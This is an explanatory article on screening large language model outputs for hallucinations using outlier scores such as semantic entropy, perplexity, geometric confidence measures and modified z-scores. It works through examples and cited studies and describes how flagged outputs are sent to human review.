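# Outlier scores as a screen for AI hallucinations, and the human review of flagged outputs

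## How an outlier screen works

An outlier screen selects outputs of an AI model for checking. It gives each output a number, flags those with unusually high or low numbers, and sends them to a person or to a stronger automatic check. The rest go through unread. Organisations want such a filter because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hallucinate, meaning that they present as fact things that are false or that their source does not support. The false statements read as fluently as the true ones, and a firm that has a model read thousands of documents cannot pay people to verify every line. A flagged output may well be correct, and the follow-up check is meant to establish whether it is.

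### From score to second look

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

A screen needs a score before it can do anything with these answers. A confidence score is a number meant to say how sure the model is of an output, and builders take it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, from its internal states, or from repeated answers to the same question. Repeated answers suit the birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask the model the same thing several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how widely they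 scatter. In the simplest version of their formula,

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the answers that fall into meaning group $c$. If every answer means the same, there is one group with a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. The three birthdays form three groups with a share of one third each, which gives $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, the highest value that three answers can produce. High entropy means low confidence. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, and a score based on wording alone would count them as a disagreement.

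The screen flags an output when its score reaches a set threshold. Operators usually choose the threshold using past outputs that they know to be right or wrong. If the threshold is 0.7, the screen flags the birthday, which scores 1.10. A two-to-one split among three answers scores 0.64, so it would pass at 0.7 but not at 0.5.

In the last step, escalation, the flagged answer goes to a person or a stronger check before anyone uses it. Here, a person could look up the date or the system could run a search. Farquhar and colleagues also mention simpler responses, such as declining to answer or warning the user that the answer is unreliable.

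### Scores about an output, and outputs that are numbers

Some screens use the model's numerical answer, called a predicted value, rather than the model's confidence in it. A predicted value is a number the model was asked to produce, such as a grade, a quality rating or a measurement copied out of a document.

Take a materials paper that reports a tensile strength (the greatest pulling stress that a material withstands) of 600 megapascals, and a model that extracts it as 3,000, five times too high. Xie, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection*, built a screen for this sort of error. It finds papers whose text resembles the one in question and compares the extracted values by

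$$D = \frac{|x - y|}{R}$$

where $x$ is the extracted value, $y$ a reference value for the same quantity and $R$ the range over which that quantity varies. Xie and colleagues give 100 to 2,000 megapascals as the typical range for strength. Taking $R$ as 1,900, a value of 3,000 set against a similar paper's 600 scores 1.26, while a value of 700 would have scored 0.05. The method combines this deviation with a measure of how alike the papers are, adds up the results over all the neighbouring papers, and sends any total above an adjustable threshold to a human reviewer. The errors in their experiments were artificial: they planted values three to five times outside the normal range in synthetic papers.

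The sequence is the same as for the birthday, but the number means something different. A confidence score describes an output, whereas a predicted value is the output. Screens based on the two can therefore disagree. A model might copy 3,000 from the wrong column of a table with near certainty, in which case a confidence screen would pass the value and a value screen would flag it. Or it might guess at an illegible figure with low confidence and give 650 when the paper reports 1,200. Since 650 is unremarkable among strengths of 100 to 2,000, only the low confidence could reveal the error.

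### Unusual is not the same as wrong

An outlier is an output whose score or value lies far from those of a stated comparison group, so the term has no meaning without such a group. *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal, but says the analyst must first describe the normal observations.

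Its worked example shows how much those choices affect the result. The page lists 90 numbers from 30 to 1,441. The middle half of them lies between 429.75 and 742.25, a spread of 312.5. A common rule sets a fence 1.5 spreads above the middle half, which is 1,211 here, so 1,441 is an outlier. With three spreads, the fence is 1,679.75 and 1,441 is no longer an outlier. The lower fence, 1.5 spreads below the middle half, is −39, so the rule cannot flag any positive number as too small, not even 30, whose nearest neighbour is 171. The value 1,441 would also look ordinary as a tensile strength in megapascals.

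Whether an output is wrong depends on the facts, which a comparison group does not settle, so an output can be usual or unusual, and right or wrong, in any combination. Farquhar and colleagues give examples of the two combinations that a screen would classify correctly. Asked repeatedly which European country has fado as its national music, a model answered Portugal every time, which was both usual and right. The same model gave a different function each time it was asked what the protein STARD10 does, from cell migration to the breakdown of lipids in the liver, and its main answer was false, so this output was unusual and wrong.

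*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes a case that involved the other two combinations, data that are unusual but right and data that are usual but wrong. NASA's software for satellite data relied on standard atmospheric profiles with between 200 and 650 Dobson units of ozone (the usual measure of the ozone overhead), and it flagged readings far outside that range. When the team processed the data for September and October 1983, the software rejected a large share of the readings over Antarctica. The flag worked as designed, because the readings were unusual, but they were also correct. The team noticed the problem within hours, ruled out a faulty satellite, and looked for an independent measurement, as reviewers of a flag should. The trusted ground station at the South Pole had reported about twice as much ozone, a normal amount, and this misled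 the team. The station's figures were wrong, presumably because of an operator's error, and new data from the same station did not confirm the satellite readings until October 1984.

*The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) describes the same problem in language models. In a test on legal documents, some correct extractions had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high probabilities, so no threshold on the probabilities separated the two.

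### Counting hits and misses

Because a screen can err in both directions, a single success rate says little about it. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and a screen flags 15. (The figures are invented.)

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 81 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall, which some papers call detection power, is the share of wrong outputs that the screen flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the screen flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, 6 of 15, or 40%. Precision matters most to the reviewer, because three in five flagged outputs turn out to be correct. The four errors that nobody reviewed matter most to whoever relies on the outputs. A more sensitive threshold would catch some of those four but raise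 more false alarms. Precision also depends on how common errors are, and when they are rare it can be poor even though recall and the false alarm rate look good. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes this problem for classifiers in general.

Many studies report none of these three and instead give an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. The table allows 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the wrong output has the more suspicious score in 720 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. Random scores would give about 0.50. Because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing scores, but an operator cannot work out from it how many outputs will be flagged or how many errors will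 be missed.

### Which errors count

The table assumes that somebody has already sorted the outputs into wrong and correct, but researchers disagree on how to do that, partly because they disagree on what to measure truth against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, count additions that the source does not support as hallucinations, though they say such additions are often accurate.

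Studies also differ on whether every wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of a model's errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want a stricter rule that counts only confident errors and puts answers such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure but maybe" in a separate class. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that they had done so in their own work.

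This choice changes recall even when the model, the screen and the flags stay the same. Suppose that four of the six errors the screen caught in the table were hedged answers of the "not sure but maybe" kind. Counting every wrong answer gives a recall of 60%. The stricter rule excludes those four hedged answers, which leaves six errors. The screen caught two of them, so recall drops to 33%. Farquhar and colleagues designed their score to find answers that are wrong and arbitrary, which change from one attempt to the next, but they tested it on all incorrect answers, including mistakes that a model repeats consistently because it learned them in training. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how well the score finds arbitrary errors.

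Researchers use the word "confabulations" for two nearly opposite kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary errors, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

### Where opinions divide

One view of outlier screens, found in work on semantic entropy, is that a model's low confidence marks its likely errors. Xie and colleagues apply a second view to scientific data, which is that a value out of line with comparable cases is probably a mistake. A third view is that neither method catches the worst errors, because the model states them with confidence and they fall within the normal range.

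These views differ on four questions. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detection as a statistical hypothesis test, and the first question is whether an operator who does the same can count on a stated false alarm rate once the inputs change. The second is how many of a model's errors the screens catch, and how many of their flags are worth a reviewer's time. The third is whether a check for outliers can reveal systematic bias, an error that pushes many outputs in the same direction and may shift the comparison group along with them. The fourth is whether the people who review flagged outputs correct them.

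## The view that low confidence marks likely errors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If its training data clearly establish the answer, as they do for the capital of France, nearly all the probability goes to one continuation. If the model never learned a person's birthday, it still has to write something, but hundreds of dates fit the sentence equally well. Each date gets a small share of the probability, and whichever one it writes is probably wrong. A screen could therefore find likely errors by looking for outputs that the model gave low probabilities or that change from one attempt to the next.

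Such a screen needs no reference text, database of facts or collection of past mistakes to learn from. It also works on questions whose answers nobody has looked up, as is usual when a firm uses a model to save work.

### Evidence from machine translation

The best early evidence comes from translation software, which sometimes produces fluent sentences unrelated to the original. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) give the example of a German sentence about moving into one's rooms, opening the windows and breathing deeply, which the model translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They counted a translation as a hallucination only if its content was detached from the source or it erroneously repeated words and phrases. They treated a wrong name or date as a lesser error.

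Earlier researchers had mostly provoked hallucinations, for instance by corrupting the input or moving the model to unfamiliar material. Guerreiro and colleagues wanted the ones that arise in normal use. They trained a German-to-English model on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, and had it translate the cleaned remainder, about 1.3 million sentences. They then compared ten ways of finding the hallucinations. Some were purpose-built: counting repeated phrases, looking for one translation that recurs for different sources, or checking whether the model had ignored most of the source words while writing. Another was simply the model's average log-probability per token,

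$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log P(y_k \mid y_{<k}, x)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence, $y_k$ the $k$-th token of the translation, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it and $L$ the number of tokens. The division by $L$ stops long translations from looking bad merely because they are long. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.13, and eighty such tokens have one of 0.02, although the model was equally sure of every word.

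For each method, the team took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 at random from the worst 0.4%. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. They judged 2,048 correct, found lesser errors in 1,073 and identified 294 hallucinations.

Log-probability did best among the methods that need no reference translation, and about as well as COMET, a leading quality metric that does need one. The specialised detectors did poorly. The phrase counter had no false positives but found only 32 of the 86 repetitive hallucinations. The search for recurring translations found 10 hallucinations of any kind but also flagged 18 correct translations. One attention-based rule looked for models whose attention concentrated on the end of the source sentence, and almost all the translations it flagged were correct. COMET-QE, the version of the quality metric that works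 without a reference, found less than half as many hallucinations as the simple confidence measures.

A second experiment supports the explanation behind the method. The team took 200 translations that log-probability had flagged, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds. If the model had consistently misread these sentences, such small disturbances should not have fixed the translations. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most of the hallucinations to bad luck during generation. The fully detached ones were the hardest to repair, and the team suspects that they come from sentences the model had nearly memorised.

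The design does favour the view in one respect, because the labelled set contained only translations that at least one of the ten methods had scored badly. The set therefore excluded any hallucination that all ten scored as normal, so the study ranks the methods only on errors that at least one of them can find. It cannot show what share of all hallucinations log-probability catches.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) quantified the comparison in a follow-up on the same translations, *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*. They also divided the hallucinations into fully detached (no relation to the source), strongly detached (some relation) and repetitive ones.

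| Detector | AUROC, all types | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive | False alarm rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 59% |
| Share of source words ignored | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 73% |
| Distance from normal attention | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 48% |
| LaBSE (separate model) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 27% |

The third row is the detector that the follow-up introduced. It flags a translation if the translation model's attention over the source words is far from evenly spread, or far from the attention patterns of good translations of similar length. LaBSE is a separate model, trained on more than 20 billion sentences, that compares the meaning of the source and the translation. Both beat log-probability overall, which had previously ranked first. Log-probability still needs the least extra computation of the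 four, because the model already calculates it while translating.

Log-probability is excellent at detecting fully detached hallucinations and mediocre at detecting the rest. A threshold that catches 90% of all hallucinations in the set would also flag 59% of the other translations. That figure would probably be lower in everyday use, because the set contains only translations that some method had already marked as suspicious. About a third of the other translations also contained lesser errors, which a reviewer might want to see.

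### Perplexity, and how averaging hides an error

Work on chatbots usually reports the same quantity on a different scale. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability,

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the $t$-th of $T$ tokens. It equals 1 if every token was certain and rises as the tokens become less expected. Since one can be computed from the other, perplexity and average log-probability rank outputs identically and share the same weakness.

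Take an answer of forty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. Its perplexity is $1/0.95$, or 1.05. Now let one of the tokens be an invented date to which the model gave a probability of only 0.05. The average becomes

$$-\frac{39 \ln 0.95 + \ln 0.05}{40} = \frac{2.00 + 3.00}{40} = 0.125$$

and the perplexity is $e^{0.125}$, or 1.13. The model was nineteen times less sure of the date than of any other word, and the score has barely moved. A forty-token answer with no invented date, in which every token had a probability of 0.883, would score the same 1.13. Such an answer may only reflect a free choice of wording. In a text of 400 tokens the effect of the date nearly vanishes, with a perplexity of 1.06 against 1.05.

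This may be part of why the measure did so well in translation. A fully detached hallucination is wrong from beginning to end, so its average probability stays low. The typical error in a chatbot's answer is one name, number or date in an otherwise correct sentence, and averaging can hide the low probability of that one item.

Some methods therefore use the lowest token probability in the output instead of the average. In the example, this minimum falls from 0.95 to 0.05 however long the text is, and it also shows the reviewer which word to check. The disadvantage is that harmless words can have low probabilities too, such as an unusual synonym or the first word of a sentence that could have begun in many ways. If 1% of the tokens in correct text fall below the threshold, independently of each other, then 33% of correct forty-token answers contain at least one and would raise a false alarm.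 For 400 tokens, the figure is 98%. The minimum suits short answers or single fields, such as a date in a form. In longer text, it needs to be restricted to the words that carry facts.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

Token probabilities also fall when a model has one likely answer but several likely ways to word it. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning.

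Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and the answers fall into three meanings, with seven, two and one answers. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If all ten answers were worded differently, an entropy over exact wordings would also give 2.30, even though seven of them agree.

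The sorting step uses a second language model. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match as answers to "What is the capital of France?" The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

Counting answers is the simpler of two versions. The standard version, which needs the model's probabilities, adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. If the groups in the example had totals of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, their shares would be 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and the entropy would be 0.73 instead of 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

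They tested the score on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple arithmetic problems, with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy without the sorting by meaning reached 0.69, as did a classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was right. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than its training questions. A fourth method, which shows the model several of its own answers and asks whether the main one is true, scored 0.70. It improved with model size, so its gap with semantic entropy may be narrower for larger models.

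An AUROC of 0.79 is a good result for a method that uses no knowledge of the subject, and it fairly summarizes the strength of the evidence for this view. The setting was demanding, and errors were common. Three of the collections come with passages that contain the answers, but the team withheld them because the models made too few mistakes with them. A firm that gives the model the source document is closer to the situation the experiment left out.

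The method depends on how the second model sorts answers by meaning. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the first model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The second model treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer appeared uncertain. The difference usually doesn't matter, but a lawyer checking a contract date might want the two kept apart. Somebody has to decide how finely to group the answers, and that decision affects the false alarm rate.

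Longer texts need extra steps, because a model asked to write the same paragraph again may include different facts, which looks like disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They split the texts into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and each claim's score was the entropy of these answers, averaged over its questions. This score separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Unlike an average over the whole biography, the procedure identifies which claims are suspicious, but it needs several more model calls for each one.

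### Distances inside the model

A more recent approach obtains a confidence score from a single answer. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies two scores from out-of-distribution detection to language models. These scores indicate when an input lies outside what a classifier has learned. For example, an image classifier that has learned only cats and dogs will call a photograph of a lorry a cat or a dog, because it has no other labels. Liu and colleagues observe that a language model is also a classifier, one that picks the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

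Before choosing each token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, $z$, which can be pictured as a point in space. Each token in the vocabulary has its own weight vector $w$ and, in some models, a constant $b$. The model scores every token by $w \cdot z + b$ and assigns the highest probability to the token with the highest score.

The first of the two measures is the proximity of the point to the top token's weight vector,

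$$s = \frac{w \cdot (z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ stands for the average of such points over the training data. A high value means that the point lies in the direction of the chosen token. The second is the distance to the decision boundary, the surface on which the top token and some alternative token $c$ have equal scores:

$$d_c = \frac{\lvert (w-w_c)\cdot z + (b-b_c)\rvert}{\lVert w-w_c\rVert}$$

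A small distance means that a slight change in the model's internal state would have produced another token. Liu and colleagues divide this distance by $\lVert z-\mu\rVert$ and average the result over the alternative tokens. They then average both measures over all the tokens of the answer, and low values mark likely errors.

A made-up model with two tokens shows how the two measures behave. Let the weight vectors be (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B, with no constants and $\mu$ at zero. At the point (3, 1) the scores are 3 and 1, so the model picks A. The proximity is 0.95 and the distance to the boundary is 1.41. At (2.1, 1.9) the model still picks A, but the proximity drops to 0.74 and the distance to 0.14. Both measures differ from the probability. Moving from (3, 1) to (6, 2) raises the probability of A from 88% to 98%, but the proximity stays at 0.95, and the distance to the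 boundary divided by the point's distance from $\mu$ stays at 0.45. The proximity and the divided distance depend only on the point's direction from $\mu$.

The transfer faced two obstacles. First, nobody outside the developer can compute $\mu$, because the training data are usually secret and always enormous. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where all tokens' scores are as close to equal as possible, which can be computed from the weights alone. Second, the vocabulary is large, and most tokens make no sense in any given position, so their distances provide little information. Averaging over only the 100 or 1,000 highest-scoring alternatives usually helped a little.

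The tests used questions that require some reasoning: CSQA (common sense, multiple choice), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AQuA (algebra, multiple choice). Liu and colleagues count every wrong final answer as a hallucination. The models were Meta's Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B (7 billion).

| AUROC | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | |
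| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Proximity | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Boundary distance | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Proximity | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Boundary distance | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The geometric scores lie between 0.66 and 0.78 and beat perplexity in every column, by 0.02 to 0.11. AQuA has only 254 questions, so the smaller differences there could be due to chance. The geometric scores added only about 2% to Llama's computing time, which rose from 31.9 milliseconds per token without a detector to 32.5 with the proximity score and 32.7 with the boundary distance.

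Semantic entropy does worse than perplexity here, which seems to contradict the results of Farquhar and colleagues. Liu and colleagues say methods based on repeated answers do poorly because two sound solutions to the same reasoning problem can take different routes, so comparing whole responses finds disagreement where there is none. That is plausible, but the comparison also put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. It used three answers per question where Farquhar and colleagues used ten, and it drew them at a setting that makes the model vary its answers less. With three answers, the version based on counting can produce only three different scores (0, 0.64 and 1.10), which leaves many ties. Liu and colleagues did test the effect of more answers on SelfCheckGPT, another method of this kind, and going from three to ten changed its AUROC on AQuA only from 0.66 to 0.67. They ran this test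 only on Llama, and the result may not carry over to semantic entropy.

On the larger Qwen-3-32B, the boundary distance again beat perplexity on all three sets, with 0.81 against 0.77 on GSM8K, while the proximity score fell slightly behind perplexity there. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both geometric scores reached 0.68 and perplexity 0.64. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on sets such as TriviaQA, where both right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. This limits the scores' use in screening, because much of what firms extract from documents is very short, such as a name, an amount or a date.

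### When very high probability is abnormal

All the scores so far flag only low-confidence outputs. But an output can also be unusual because it is more probable than normal text ever is.

A screen that flags only high average negative log-probability can miss outliers that score unusually low. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are so many sequences with around ten tails, even though each is less probable. An ordinary sequence has an average negative log-probability of about 0.33 per toss, and the all-heads sequence has 0.11, so the screen would rank the all-heads sequence as the most normal. Text behaves similarly, because ordinary writing regularly includes mildly surprising words and a passage without any is unusual.

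Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, met this problem with models that generate images. One such model had learned from photographs of animals and vehicles, and it assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, although it never produced anything resembling a house number. They proposed to test whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, the outputs whose average negative log-probability is close to the expected value $H$. Their rule flags a batch of $M$ inputs if

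$$\left\lvert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right\rvert > \epsilon$$

with a tolerance $\epsilon$ that they set from ordinary data held back from training. The absolute value makes the test two-sided, so too probable is as suspicious as too improbable. For the model trained on photographs, the rule flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of batches of ordinary photographs.

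Text that is too probable is usually repetitive. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared machine-written text with human text and concluded that choosing the most probable continuation is the wrong aim for open-ended writing. According to *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that read scanned documents, they also showed that a repeated phrase becomes more probable with each repetition, so the model can get stuck in a loop. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces part of the problem to training data, finding that a model tends to repeat itself more when its training data contain more repeated words.

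Averaging over all the tokens then hides the error. In a 100-token output, for example, the first ten tokens might each have a probability of 0.3 and the other ninety, which form the loop, 0.99. The output's perplexity would be 1.14. A sound paragraph in which every token has a probability of 0.7 would have a perplexity of 1.43 and look less reliable. This may be why log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.71 on the repetitive hallucinations in the translation data, against 0.96 on the fully detached ones.

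A two-sided test would flag the loop, but it needs a suitable comparison group. The one-word answer "Paris" may have a probability of 0.99 and be correct, so a lower limit derived from paragraphs would flag many correct short answers. Separate limits for each type and length of output would avoid this. The attention-based detector of Guerreiro and colleagues similarly compares a translation only with others whose length is within 10% of its own. A program that counts repeated phrases is a simpler way to detect loops, and the one in the translation study raised no false alarms.

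The evidence for the two-sided test comes from images, mostly judged in batches, but a screen for text has to judge one output at a time. The test also fails when normal and unusual inputs get similar probabilities, and better calibration cannot fix this. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on photographs of faces gave pictures of animals and vehicles almost exactly the same spread of probabilities as faces, so no upper or lower threshold on probability could separate the two.

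### Access to token probabilities

The scores an operator can use depend on what the model's supplier reveals. Perplexity, average log-probability and the lowest token probability require the probability of each token the model writes. The geometric scores require the model's internal state and its final layer of weights, so in practice they can be used only on models the operator runs.

Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama or Qwen has all of this. Access to commercial models run on the supplier's computers varies and can change. GPT-4's output probabilities were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but available by the time they published in 2024. An operator has to check the current documentation for the exact model and version, and a screen built on probabilities can stop working if the firm moves to a model that doesn't provide them.

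When a model hides its probabilities, users can still ask it the same question several times and apply the counting version of semantic entropy, which needs only the answers. Farquhar and colleagues devised this version for such models. Ten answers per question take roughly ten times as much computation to generate as one, and their meanings must then be compared.

*SelfCheck-Eval* describes a cheaper calculation on the repeated answers, which estimates the missing probabilities from word counts. It pools the sampled answers with the one under examination and gives each word $t$ the probability

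$$\hat p(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t)+1}{N+|V|}$$

where $N$ is the total number of words and $|V|$ the number of different ones. The added 1 keeps rare words from getting extreme values. Suppose the pool has 1,100 words, 300 of them different. A surname that appears in all eleven answers gets 12/1,400, or 0.0086, and a year that appears only in the answer under examination gets 2/1,400, or 0.0014. The year stands out as the likely invention. An unusual but correct synonym would stand out in the same way, so the method also adds up the probabilities of words with very similar meanings.

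In translation, an outside model can replace the missing probabilities. LaBSE needs only the source and the translation, and it beat log-probability on the data of Guerreiro and colleagues. Open questions usually have no source text to compare with, so the user can only ask the same question several times and compare the answers. This exposes an error only if the model does not make it every time.

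## The view that values out of line with comparable cases mark likely errors

An outlier screen compares a predicted value with the values of comparable cases, so it might reveal a wrong number even when the model's confidence score is high. If nineteen papers on similar alloys give tensile strengths between 400 and 900 megapascals and the model reports 3,000 for the twentieth, a careful reader would check that paper again. The screen has to flag unusually low values as well as high ones, because a misplaced decimal point can make a number ten times too small as easily as ten times too large.

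An outlier screen needs a group of comparable cases and a measure of how far a value lies from that group. Textbooks describe many such measures, but the best-known one fails in small groups.

### Measuring the distance from the group

The best-known measure is the z-score,

$$z = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the group and $s$ its sample standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the values from the mean. A common rule flags every value with a z-score above 3 or below −3. In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, only about one value in 370 lies that far out.

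In a group of ten, this rule never flags anything. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives the example of a group in which 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 occur twice each and 2.4, 2.5, 8.2 and 8.3 once each. The 8.2 and the 8.3 obviously do not belong with the rest, but their z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91 because these two values themselves raise the mean to 3.54 and the standard deviation to 2.49.

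The same limit applies to any ten numbers. Let $D$ be the distance of one value from the mean of a group of $n$. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the other $n-1$ deviations must add up to $D$ in the opposite direction. The sum of their squares is smallest if they share this total equally, in which case it is $D^2/(n-1)$. The variance therefore cannot be smaller than

$$s^2 \geq \frac{1}{n-1}\left(D^2 + \frac{D^2}{n-1}\right) = \frac{nD^2}{(n-1)^2}$$

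and it follows that

$$|z| = \frac{D}{s} \leq \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For ten values the limit is $9/\sqrt{10}$, or 2.85. Even if the 8.3 were replaced with a billion, its score would not exceed 2.85. With eleven values the limit is 3.02, so the rule can flag a value only if the other ten are nearly identical. With twenty values the limit is 4.25.

A threshold that depends on the size of the group solves part of the problem. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a test of this type, which compares the largest z-score with a cut-off of about 2.29 for ten values (at the usual 5% level). But the test assumes the group contains at most one outlier. In the example, the 8.2 and the 8.3 both pass because each increases the standard deviation and so lowers the other's z-score. NIST recommends other tests for anyone who suspects more than one outlier.

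Iglewicz and Hoaglin prefer to replace the mean and the standard deviation with measures that a few wild values cannot move. Their modified z-score is

$$M = \frac{0.6745\,(x-\tilde{x})}{\text{MAD}}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the median of the group and MAD is the median of the absolute distances from it. The constant 0.6745 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normal and plentiful. They suggest flagging anything beyond 3.5 in either direction. The median of the ten numbers is 2.45. The distances from it run from 0.05 to 5.85, and their median is 0.15. The 8.3 then scores $0.6745 \times 5.85/0.15$, or 26.3, while the 2.1 scores −1.6.

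The modified z-score also works when one outlier is high and another is low. In a second example, eight values lie between 0.89 and 1.11 and the other two are 0.76 and 2.34. The value 0.76 has an ordinary z-score of −0.79, which looks normal because 2.34 inflates the standard deviation, but its modified z-score is −4.72.

The modified score can't be calculated when more than half the group share exactly the same value, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. This could easily happen with a field such as test temperature, which many papers give as 25 °C, so an operator needs a fallback rule.

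Any of these rules will flag some ordinary values, because large groups have extremes by chance. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that a single draw from a standard normal distribution has a 0.135% chance of reaching 3, while the largest of 100 draws has a 12.6% chance. The fence at 1.5 spreads beyond the middle half flags at least one value in about 20% of groups of ten normally distributed values and in 52% of groups of a hundred. Iglewicz and Hoaglin therefore use loose rules to decide which values to investigate, and ask for a formal, conservative rule before anyone discards a value.

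### Peer Context Outlier Detection, step by step

A good measure is no help if the group is wrong. A tensile strength of 3,000 megapascals is absurd for an aluminium alloy and ordinary for carbon fibre. Peer Context Outlier Detection, the method of Xie and colleagues, uses the text of the papers to find the right comparison group. It works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the chosen value, such as the strength, from every paper.
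2. A second model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, converts each paper into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Papers with similar topics, methods and terminology get similar lists.
3. The program measures how alike two papers are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A paper's nearest neighbours are its peer group.
4. The program gives each paper a surprise score, which combines similarity to the peers with deviation from their values.
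5. It flags every paper whose score exceeds a threshold $T$, which the operator can adjust.
6. An expert reviews the flagged papers, starting with the highest score.

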